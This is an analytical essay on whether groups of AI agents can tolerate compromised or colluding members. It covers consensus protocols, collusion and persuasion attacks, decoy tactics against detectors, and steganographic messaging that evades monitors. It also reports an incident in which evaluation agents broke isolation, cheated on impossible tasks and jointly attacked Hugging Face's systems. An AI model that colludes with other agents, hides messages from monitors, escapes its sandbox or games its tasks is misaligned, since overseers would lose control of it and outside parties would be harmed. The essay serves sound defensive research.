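Castro and Liskov assume "independent node failures" but also allow for an adversary that "can coordinate faulty nodes". These assumptions are compatible because the first is about how machines become faulty and the second is about what they do afterwards. The proof that the replicas agree relies only on a limit on the number of faulty machines, so it holds even if those machines coordinate. The independence assumption makes that limit believable.

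If each replica has the earlier 5% yearly chance of compromise and compromises are independent, the yearly chance of exceeding the limit is about 1.4% with four replicas, which tolerate one compromise, and about 0.1% with ten, which tolerate three. If one shared flaw accounts for the whole 5%, the chance stays at 5% regardless of the number of replicas.

Castro and Liskov say that for failures to be independent under attack, each machine should run different code and a different operating system, and have its own root password and administrator. For AI agents, the equivalents would be different models from different developers, run by different operators. Four of the five invoice workers share a model, so the company has little basis for assuming that at most two are compromised.

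The invoice team has a more basic problem with this approach. The Byzantine results are about agents that can stand in for one another, but the team's workers do different jobs, and a matcher can't outvote an account checker. To tolerate one compromised matcher, the company would have to run three matchers on every invoice. Three are enough because they report to a coordinator that the threat model trusts, and it can take the majority. (They would need a fourth only if they had to reach agreement among themselves with unsigned messages.) But all three would read the same delivery note. Unlike a file server, which can store a malicious document without becoming malicious, a language model may obey one, so hidden text that takes over one matcher might well take over the others.

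Replication also looks more expensive for agents than for files. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran only 3% slower than a standard one on their benchmark, a far smaller slowdown than in the replicated registry that Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru studied. Storing four copies of a file is cheap, but running a large language model four times costs roughly four times as much, before any overhead from the protocol.

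### Six malicious agents out of seven

Some methods for language-model agents are reported to tolerate far more than one third of the agents being malicious. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, CP-WBFT, works with six malicious agents out of seven.

Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. The confidence is either a number the model outputs or an estimate from a small classifier, which has learned from examples which of the model's internal activations go with right answers.

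With the classifier and every agent connected to every other, average accuracy rose from 14.29% to 100%. The starting figure is one in seven, the average when one agent is always right and the other six are always wrong.

However, the six "malicious" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could, not trying to mislead anyone. They ran Llama 3 alongside an honest Llama 3.1, or GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, picked so that the stronger model would tend to succeed and the weaker one fail. The method therefore had to find one good answer among seven, using a classifier trained to recognise good answers. In one of the runs with stated confidence, on maths questions, the seven agents' initial accuracy averaged 70%. Even if the honest agent got every question right, the six malicious ones must have been right about 65%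 of the time.

This is consistent with Lamport and colleagues' theorem, which is about traitors who lie. A liar can exploit CP-WBFT when it uses stated confidence, because one agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 for a wrong answer beats four honest agents who agree on the right one at 0.95 each.

### A limit on each agent's neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, exploited this weakness and proposed a replacement, Self-Anchored Consensus. It has no coordinator, and agents communicate only with their neighbours in a network, so the limit has to apply to the number of compromised agents among each agent's neighbours.

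Earlier work on networks of machines calls a set of agents F-local if every agent outside the set has at most F neighbours inside it. If every agent talks to every other, requiring the compromised agents to form an F-local set is the same as capping their number at F. In a sparse network, the same requirement can allow many more. A hundred agents with six neighbours each could include twenty compromised ones and still satisfy a limit of F = 2, but only if the twenty were well spread out, and an attacker who chose which agents to compromise would not spread them out.

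The network must also be connected enough. Otherwise, two groups of agents could settle on different answers and each ignore the other. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. Self-Anchored Consensus lets an agent ignore up to F neighbours, so an agent needs F+1 neighbours outside its group to be sure of hearing from one. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for (F+1)-robust networks. A fully connected team of seven is 4-robust, the highest possible for that size, which allows F = 3.

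The method works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question, then prompts its own model to grade the answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and grades theirs in the same way, ignoring any confidence that they claim.
3. Among the neighbours whose answers it graded below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers with their grades, and the model either revises its answer or keeps it.

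The agents then repeat the exchange. Six rounds with seven agents take 91 model calls per question.

Lee and colleagues prove that no answer surviving an honest agent's filter has a lower grade than the worst-graded answer from a reliable agent. If a bad answer survived with a grade below every reliable one, the agent would have discarded F answers graded no higher, which would also be bad. The agent would then have F+1 bad neighbours, one more than the limit allows. This argument, too, holds whether or not the bad neighbours collude.

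But this guarantee covers only grades. If the grading model can't tell a polished wrong answer from a right one, the wrong answer passes through the filter without violating the guarantee. The second property they prove is that after each agent discards F neighbours, some agent's messages can still reach all the others, but that agent need not be honest. Because neither property guarantees that the honest agents will agree, the method can set F to 3 in a team of seven, where Lamport and colleagues' bound allows only two traitors.

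### The seven-agent experiment

The main experiments used four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker. The weak models count towards the limit F because a model that is often wrong looks much like a compromised one from outside. With two weak models, an F of 3 therefore allows only one attacker.

The attacker sent stale answers that a weak model had written for unrelated questions, and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows results for fully connected teams. "Strong agents" is the strong models' accuracy before and after the discussion, and "honest majority" is the share of questions that a majority vote of the six honest agents got right.

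| Questions | CP-WBFT: strong agents | CP-WBFT: honest majority | Self-Anchored Consensus: strong agents | Self-Anchored Consensus: honest majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | 81% → 50% | 49% | 81% → 78% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 85% → 17% | 17% | 83% → 82% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, a harder maths contest | 78% → 0% | 0% | 74% → 67% | 77% |

One lying agent out of seven reduced CP-WBFT's score on the contest problems to zero, even though that proportion is well within the classical limit. This clearly refutes the earlier claim, at least for the version that relies on stated confidence. Self-Anchored Consensus mostly preserved the correct answers the strong agents already had.

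The comparison is less informative about Self-Anchored Consensus, because the attack was aimed at the method it was compared with. Self-Anchored Consensus ignores claimed confidence, so claiming a confidence of 1.0 has no effect on it. The only other part of the attack is that the agent answers the wrong question, which a competent grader should notice. A serious attacker would write wrong answers designed to earn high grades.

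These runs can't test collusion because they have only one attacker, but later experiments in the same work have more. On HMMT-25, another maths contest, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three attackers, and the honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems, compared with 10.0% with CP-WBFT. In a further test on 30 maths problems, Lee and colleagues varied the number of attackers from one to three, and the honest majority's accuracy stayed between 83.3% and 96.7%. But every attacker replayed off-topic answers, and none coordinated. Three colluders could have agreed on one plausible wrong answer and presented it as three separate opinions. The proof covers how colluders affect the filter, but nobody has measured how they affect the model that reads what the filter lets through.

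### Evaluators who collude

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, did test collusion, though on a very small scale. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question separately and evaluator agents grade every answer on five criteria. Their threat model explicitly allows Byzantine agents to collude and requires an honest majority in each group.

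The system combines the grades by treating each evaluator's five marks as a point in five-dimensional space and finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' points. A single extreme grader can shift an ordinary average by any amount, but a minority of extreme grades has only a limited effect on the geometric median.

The test used one question, with eight honest evaluators and ten workers, one of them malicious. Jo and Park then added colluding evaluators who gave the malicious worker full marks and every other worker zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six colluders, but chose the malicious worker's answer with seven.

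This matches their formula, which allows six Byzantine evaluators out of fifteen. Still, eight of the fifteen were honest when the system failed, probably because the seven colluders gave identical grades while the honest evaluators disagreed with one another. Jo and Park make the same point in general terms: wide differences between honest evaluators make it easier for Byzantine ones to influence the result. Here, the honest evaluators' grades for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer finished with a combined score of 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2. With three to six colluders, some honest workers' answers had already fallen below the malicious one.

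In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals can pass on the order they received, but honest language models grading an essay have no fixed value to pass on. The more their grades differ, the more a coordinated minority can influence the outcome.

### Agents with random outputs

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents at all. Classical protocols assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour, but a language model's outputs are random and its reasoning is opaque. The survey adds that the number of compromised agents can change while the system runs.

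Some evidence supports the first complaint. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number over another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning in the instructions that traitors might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on a bad value.

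The models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), so the percentages may not be a good guide to the best current models. More importantly, the models chose the numbers, interpreted each other's messages and decided when to stop, so they were running the protocol as well as taking part in it. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly, so their theorem doesn't cover a model that puts off deciding until the deadline.

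The remedy is to let ordinary software run the protocol and have the models supply only the inputs. Castro and Liskov addressed a mild version of this problem. Replicas must be deterministic, but a file's "last modified" time depends on each machine's clock. Where a service needs it, they collect proposed values from 2f+1 replicas, have all the replicas agree on that collection, and then apply a fixed rule such as taking the median. Correct replicas then get the same result even when the proposed values differ.

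Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried something close to this on the same kind of number game, with fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model. Before each agent saw the proposals, a simple filter removed the B lowest and the B highest, where B is the number of attackers. In one set of runs, with ten per setting, agreement rose from 10% to 100% with two attackers and from 30% to 100% with four. Both numbers of attackers are well inside the classical limit, so agreement was achievable even where the unfiltered agents failed to reach it. The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set it for six attackers and there were fewer, which matters because a defender usually knows only an upper bound on the number of attackers.

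These attackers had a joint plan, with some instructed to push low and others to push high so that the honest agents would split. But they didn't know about the filter, which removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could stay inside the honest range. The 100% is an experimental result that the classical theorem doesn't guarantee, because a language model still chose each new number after the filtering.

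### From numbers to words

Classical protocols count identical values, but two honest agents can give the same answer in different words. Nor can a protocol take the median of several paragraphs, as it can with numbers. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol for this case, in which agents judge whether evidence supports a claim and explain their reasoning. The protocol requires at least 3f+1 agents and signatures from 2f+1 of them, and it assumes that Byzantine agents coordinate.

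The protocol turns each response into a point in space and accepts those that lie close enough together. Honest responses were too scattered for this to work. The acceptance radius was 0.65 radians, but one honest response in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre. Of the attacks written to evade detection, which kept the honest verdict and corrupted only the reasoning, 90% fell inside the radius. When Xu and colleagues restricted the format of the answers, the honest scatter shrank about twentyfold while the attacks stayed as far away as before, which made filtering workable. A designer who wants a Byzantine guarantee should therefore have agents return something like "pass" or "fail" wherever the task allows it.

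Short answers don't remove every problem. While auditing their own protocol, Xu and colleagues found that two Byzantine agents could control its verdict. Eight honest agents vote five to three for "insufficient evidence" over "support". Both attackers vote "support", and the published tie-breaking rule resolves the five-five tie in its favour. The protocol then certifies the verdict of the honest minority, with two attackers among its five backers. One attacker alone would lose five to four.

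Every theorem about the protocol still held, because none of them guaranteed that the honest majority would win. The problem arose in a closely divided vote, a case that Lamport and colleagues set aside, but here one of the two verdicts could plainly be wrong. Four lines of code that prevent a tie from being certified fixed it, and they reduced the share of rounds ending in a decision by at most two percentage points.

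The survey's other objection, that the number of compromised agents can change during a run, is harder to answer. If a compromised agent can infect others through ordinary messages, a limit that holds at the start of a run may fail later. Castro and Liskov's limit applies to replicas that are faulty at the same time, so an operator can stay within it by restoring compromised agents faster than the attacker compromises more. Otherwise no voting rule helps, because the problem is a false assumption about f, not the randomness of the models.

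## The case for assuming that compromised agents coordinate

Some researchers treat collusion as the normal case, most simply because a single attacker is often behind several compromised agents. A thief who can hide text in a delivery note can also hide it on a supplier's website, and anyone who tampers with a model controls every agent that runs on it. Such an attacker needs no accomplice, so the conflicting interests that Kamara and colleagues counted on to prevent collusion don't exist.

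*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares coordination among compromised agents with older attacks on the internet. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, someone takes over many weak machines and has them all send traffic to one target until it fails. In a brigading campaign, a group of people or bots floods a site's voting or moderation system to promote or bury a post. One machine or bot would achieve very little alone, so anyone who collects compromised machines has a strong reason to direct them all at the same target.

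Agents can carry out a joint plan without exchanging messages, as with the invoice thief who planted one instruction in two places. Schroeder de Witt cites another example, in which Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to get language models to write code with a security hole in it. Claude 3 Opus was skilled enough but tended to refuse. Llama 2 70B, with its safeguards disabled, was willing but less capable. Alone, each succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the job and gave each model the parts that suited it, the success rate rose to 43%.

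A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used a similar method in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking tasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out. In both examples, the attacker ran its own team of agents rather than taking over members of someone else's. The examples show what an attacker can do with several agents, but not how often an attacker gets control of several agents in a company's team.

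Collusion can also be very hard to detect. Schroeder de Witt cites work by Motwani and colleagues in which language models passed hidden messages to each other in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. Nobody had trained them to do this. Larger models were better at it, and they did better still when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. If two agents share a secret key in advance, they can hide messages that no statistical test can detect. A company that looks for collusion and finds none therefore has only weak evidence that its agents aren't colluding.

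Finally, agents may arrive at a joint plan that no attacker gave them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which Anderson quotes, warns that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson thinks this is especially likely among copies of one model, because whatever leads one copy astray will tend to do the same to the others. Agents that go wrong without an attacker are not compromised in the sense used here, but the same tendency would help an attacker, who could give two copies of a model the same goal and leave them to work out compatible ways of reaching it.

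These arguments support the claim that collusion is possible much better than the claim that it is common. Assuming collusion also has a drawback, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. If every agent must suspect its teammates of being secretly malicious, the sensible response may be to stop cooperating, and then there is little point in having a team.

Whether to assume collusion matters most for defences that rest on experiments, since the Byzantine guarantees hold either way.

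### Agents that were supposed to be separate

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they exchanged messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

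Two outside researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety lab Redwood Research investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances because the results would help the others, which is strong evidence that they were following a common plan.

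The incident weakens one argument for assuming non-collusion, that attackers inside a team may be unable to notice each other. These agents had no approved way to communicate, but they found an unapproved one. Anyone who relies on separation to prevent collusion now has to show that the separation works.

But no outsider had compromised these agents, so the incident doesn't show how often one attacker controls several agents, or whether two unrelated fraudsters would join forces if they met. The OpenAI agents had a common aim and, in most cases, the same training in collaboration, while a supplier padding a bill and a corrupt employee at an outside firm have neither.

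OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Anderson points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so they were hardly a random sample. The investigators had only six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

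It is harder to establish how much the agents gained by working together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents did for the same amount of text processed. Each independent agent had its own section of code to search, and one agent can find a flaw that sits within one section, so the agents had little to gain from coordinating.

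### When a joint plan changes a vote

The value of collusion depends on how a team combines its members' work, and is easy to calculate for a vote. Suppose five agents vote on a question with four options, of which A is correct. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Two of the agents are compromised, and they both vote for B if they collude, while one votes for B and the other for C if they act separately.

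| Votes of the three honest agents | Attackers back B and C | Attackers both back B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A wins | A wins |
| A, A, D | A wins | A and B tie |
| A, A, C | A and C tie | A and B tie |
| A, A, B | A and B tie | B wins |
| A, D, D | D wins | B and D tie |

If all three honest agents are right, they outvote the attackers whether or not the attackers collude. If only one is right, the team always gets the question wrong, although collusion can change which wrong answer it gives. Collusion affects whether the team is right only when exactly two honest agents are right and the third has not chosen C.

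Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent and equally likely to fall on each of the three wrong options. A team of five honest agents would then answer wrongly about 3% of the time. If two of the five are compromised, this rises to 23% when they act separately and 36% when they collude. Two compromised agents therefore add about 20 percentage points, and collusion adds another 13. Collusion's contribution is always one third of the chance that exactly two of the three honest agents are right, so it can't exceed about 15 points, whatever the honest agents' accuracy.

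Collusion helps an attacker more when the attack needs one particular wrong answer, such as B. B wins 11% of the time when only one attacker backs it, and 35% of the time when both do. Collusion therefore triples the chance of success for a thief who gets paid only if the answer is B, but raises it by about half for a saboteur who will accept any wrong answer.

A stricter voting rule makes coordination matter even more. Suppose an answer needs at least three votes, and the team refers the question to a person if no answer gets three. A lone supporter of B then needs two honest agents to make the same mistake, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Two colluding supporters need only one honest agent to choose B, which happens about 19% of the time. The stricter rule reduces both risks, but it increases the colluders' advantage from threefold to almost fifteenfold.

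The invoice team is an even stronger example because all its checks must agree before it pays an invoice. If one attacker gets the matcher to pass a forged invoice and another gets the account checker to pass a different one, the team pays neither. Safeguards that require agreement are very effective against lone attackers, so collusion weakens them the most.

### Two attackers in a discussion

A model of the vote alone leaves out persuasion. In many teams the agents talk before they vote, so an attacker can also change the honest agents' minds. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested separate and colluding attackers in such discussions.

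Tao and colleagues tested teams of five agents, two of them malicious. The agents talked for up to three rounds, then one of them, the Decision Maker, considered what everyone had said and chose the final answer. The tests used three open-weight models and 100 questions from each of five datasets: one of general knowledge, three of arithmetic word problems and one of programming tasks. An attack counted as successful if the team chose a wrong answer.

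The separate attacks took two forms. In misinformation injection, each malicious agent confidently made false claims. In dark personality injection, the attacker's instructions gave each malicious agent a disruptive personality.

The colluding agents followed one of three strategies. In false consensus, they endorsed each other's statements and claimed early that the team was close to agreement. In targeted suppression, they attacked the credibility of one honest agent in every round. In group exclusion, they supported each other and rejected whatever anyone else proposed. The joint plan came from their instructions, which named the accomplice and a wrong answer to promote. They had no private channel, so during the discussion they could coordinate only through what everyone could read.

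The table gives the average attack success rate over the five datasets, with every agent able to hear every other.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: misinformation | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Separate: dark personality | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| Colluding: false consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Colluding: targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
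| Colluding: group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Attackers acting separately succeeded 27–47% of the time on average, compared with 43–54% for attackers that colluded. The best colluding strategy outperformed the best separate one by about 15 percentage points on DeepSeek-V3.1, 19 on Qwen3-32B and 7 on Qwen3-235B.

Separate attackers did better than some colluding ones in individual tests. On GSM8K, an arithmetic dataset, misinformation succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3-235B, compared with 46% for false consensus and 49% for targeted suppression. On the general-knowledge questions, misinformation succeeded 49% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 38% for targeted suppression and 40% for group exclusion. The best colluding strategy beat the best separate one for every model and dataset, but sometimes only narrowly. On GSM8K with Qwen3-235B, group exclusion reached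 54%, one percentage point ahead of misinformation. A colluding strategy was also more likely to come first because there were three of them and only two separate ones.

Colluding agents can always choose to act separately, so the cases where they did worse than agents that didn't collude show only that a particular plan was poor, not that collusion is harmless.

The larger problem is that the two conditions differ in more than coordination. The colluding agents had detailed advice on persuasion: add a new reason with every endorsement, use neutral professional language, and say that time is short when the discussion drifts. The instructions for targeted suppression suggested citing research reports and expert opinions. A lone attacker could use most of these tactics, so some of the measured advantage may come from better instructions rather than coordination.

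The results for separate attackers suggest that their instructions matter a great deal. On Qwen3-235B, switching from dark personalities to misinformation raised the success rate by 20.6 points, though the attackers did not collude in either case. That is larger than the advantage of the best colluding strategy on any of the three models. A cleaner experiment would give separate attackers the same persuasive advice as colluding ones and remove only the accomplice and the shared wrong answer.

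Tao and colleagues' results also differ between experiments. When they compared communication networks using DeepSeek-V3.1, the three colluding strategies succeeded 53.6%, 57.2% and 56.2% of the time in fully connected teams. These rates are 7 to 14 points higher than those for the same model in the main comparison, a difference about as large as the effect of collusion. In networks where agents heard from fewer teammates, colluders succeeded 44–48% of the time, but those tests included no attackers acting separately for comparison.

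Colluding agents are probably more persuasive than separate ones, since the averages favour collusion on all three models. The results don't give a reliable estimate of how much more persuasive they are.

### Colluders who leave a trail

Coordination can also expose attackers. In Tao and colleagues' defence, also called GroupGuard, an auditor agent labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information. The auditor then maps who supports and challenges whom, and looks for groups that mostly praise each other and attack outsiders.

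Suspected agents must next answer multiple-choice questions designed to reveal a tendency to collude. In one question, a colleague reviewing code has found a missing check, and the most incriminating answer is to recruit others to defend the code as it stands. The system then blocks all messages from the agents it judges malicious.

GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%, depending on the model and the strategy. A rival detector that uses a trained neural network came within about two and a half points of GroupGuard in every case. Adding the questions to the map raised accuracy against false consensus from 63.4% to 83.2%. Under that attack, blocking the suspects brought the accuracy of the DeepSeek teams back to 94.2%. However, about one in five of the agents that GroupGuard accused of false consensus was honest, which is a serious drawback in a team that needs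 members to challenge each other.

The attackers in these tests were also unusually conspicuous. They had instructions to endorse each other immediately and explicitly, and the auditor looks for mutual endorsement. Two agents that agreed on an answer beforehand and then ignored each other would leave much less evidence. In the invoice team, whose workers never message each other, they would leave none. Tao and colleagues accept that real attackers may disguise themselves better.

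### Plans that need two agents to succeed

Results from *TAMAS* seem at first to weaken the case for assuming coordination. The benchmark includes an attack by one "Byzantine" agent, which returns false, arbitrary or missing results, and an attack by two colluding agents. Each team had four agents, and each attack had ten test cases in each of five fields, such as finance and healthcare. The researchers used AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, to run ten models in three kinds of team: one with a coordinator, one in which agents took fixed turns, and one in which each agent chose who went next.

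The lone agent succeeded in 20–70% of cases, compared with 0–34% for the colluding pair, and did better in all thirty combinations of model and team.

However, these figures are based on very different definitions of success. The lone agent only had to mislead the team or make the task fail, while the colluding attack counted only if both agents used a harmful tool supplied by the attacker. At least one colluder did so in 10–48% of cases, a range that also includes teams on a second framework. With GPT-4o agents taking fixed turns, at least one colluder used its tool in 48% of cases, but both did so in only 6%.

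The top of the colluders' range is also doubtful. It comes from Llama-3.1-8B, for which *TAMAS* reports that both agents used their tools in 34% of cases but at least one did in only 20%. The two figures cannot both be right. Without that result, the highest figure is 16%.

So *TAMAS* doesn't establish whether two agents cause more harm with a plan than without one, but it does show that a plan that depends on two agents can easily fail because one of them doesn't do its part. The models it tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's. The invoice thief can't avoid the risk that one agent will fail, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the team would do better to use one agent, or to give two agents separate ways of causing trouble.

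Colluding agents can also sacrifice one member as a decoy. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on a detector that learns what normal agents' answers look like and flags the agents that differ most from the rest of the team. One of three compromised agents wrote something completely unrelated to the question before giving its answer, to attract the detector's attention, while the other two pushed their wrong answers less conspicuously.

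The table compares this with the ordinary attack, which had no decoy. It shows success rates on commonsense questions after three rounds, for three layouts of the communication network.

| Layout | Ordinary, no defence | Decoy, no defence | Ordinary, with BlindGuard | Decoy, with BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 31.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Star | 50.3% | 35.7% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| Random | 42.0% | 30.8% | 30.0% | 17.6% |

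In undefended teams, the decoy lowered the attack's success rate by 10 to 15 points in these layouts, and from 33.0% to 27.5% in a fourth, a tree. This is probably because an agent that starts by talking nonsense persuades fewer of its teammates. The decoy attack also succeeded less often than the ordinary one against BlindGuard.

The test gave the decoy little chance to work, though, because Miao and colleagues had the detector flag exactly three agents, the same as the number of attackers. The decoy was one of those attackers, so the detector could flag it and still have a flag for each of its two partners. A decoy is much more useful against a defence that stops at the first culprit. The auditor that Laws and colleagues built names only one agent, so an obvious offender could be named while its accomplice stayed in the team. Nobody has yet tested the auditor against such a pair.

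## Whether one agent's compromise makes another's more likely

A low limit f on the number of compromised agents is believable only if compromises are largely independent. They are not independent if one event can compromise several agents through a shared model, document or tool, or if a compromised agent can pass the attack to its teammates.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, so an attacker needs three of them, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least three is the sum of these terms:

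- exactly three: 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.0077%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 0.0001%
- all five: 0.02⁵, which is negligible

The total is about 0.008%, or one year in 13,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each agent's 2% risk comes from an event that compromises all five, such as tampering with a model they share. That event has a 0.2% chance and always gives the attacker a majority. Each agent also has a separate 1.8% risk, which gives a 0.0057% chance of a majority by the same calculation as before. The overall chance is 0.2% + 99.8% × 0.0057%, or about 0.21%. This is about 26 times the chance when all compromises are independent, although each agent's own risk has barely changed.

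The method comes from reliability engineering, where it is called the beta-factor model. Beta, here 0.1, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Engineers use the model to estimate how often a backup will fail along with the equipment it is supposed to replace. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, allow for events that hit some components and spare others.

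Adding agents hardly helps when they share a cause of compromise, as with Castro and Liskov's replicas. Even if a shared cause accounts for only 1% of each agent's risk, a majority is about 3.5 times as likely to be compromised as it would be if the agents' risks were independent.

Real common causes often make failures more likely rather than certain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each language model a hidden score made of a factor common to all the models and some noise of its own, and the model makes an error when its score crosses a threshold. An unlucky value of the common factor therefore makes every model more likely to fail. To use either approach on compromised agents, an analyst needs to know how much of the risk is shared, and there is no good public record of attacks on agent teams from which to estimate it. The nearest thing researchers have measured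 at scale is how often different models make the same ordinary mistakes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one it was 42%, compared with 13%.

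Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only two to seven percentage points. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different developers, so using the best model from each of several developers gives less variety than it appears to.

The random baseline exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors when their answers are correct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

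In that experiment, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. N answers with correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.65. Even an unlimited number of answers with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1.7.

Those models were small, but larger ones behave similarly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

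### From shared mistakes to shared vulnerability

Whether two models make the same honest mistakes is only indirect evidence of whether the same attack would work on both, because exam questions are fixed, while an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Two models that make different everyday mistakes are both at risk if the attacker finds one text that fools both. And models that get the same legal questions wrong may still respond very differently to hidden instructions, because resistance to those depends partly on separate training.

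Shared mistakes matter more directly when one agent checks another's work. *PlanFlip* (2026) tested instructions planted in a team's planning stage, in 3,479 runs across nine models. A critic built on the same model as the planner tended to miss the corrupted plan, and *PlanFlip* concludes that security requires a mix of models.

The best direct evidence of shared vulnerability comes from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take over agents running on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). A contestant controlled part of one email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

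Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus.

Suppose the invoice team's matcher runs on Opus and its account checker on Gemini, and the thief plants the same text for both. If the two models' weaknesses were independent, a text would beat both about 0.04% of the time (0.5% for Opus × 8.5% for Gemini). But at least 44% of the texts that beat Opus also beat Gemini, so a text would beat both at least 0.2% of the time, about five times as often. Two copies of Opus might resist the thief about as well as this mixed pair. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally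 beaten, at least half worked again, which is within the range for attacks that beat Opus and were then tried on other companies' models.

These figures are rough because forty-four attacks is a small sample and the models date from 2025. Contestants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model to the next, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are. And they saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, which the invoice thief would not. Still, one template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier contest, in which a single text produced violations in 45–58% of the behaviours tested on three Gemini models and in 33% on two models from other companies.

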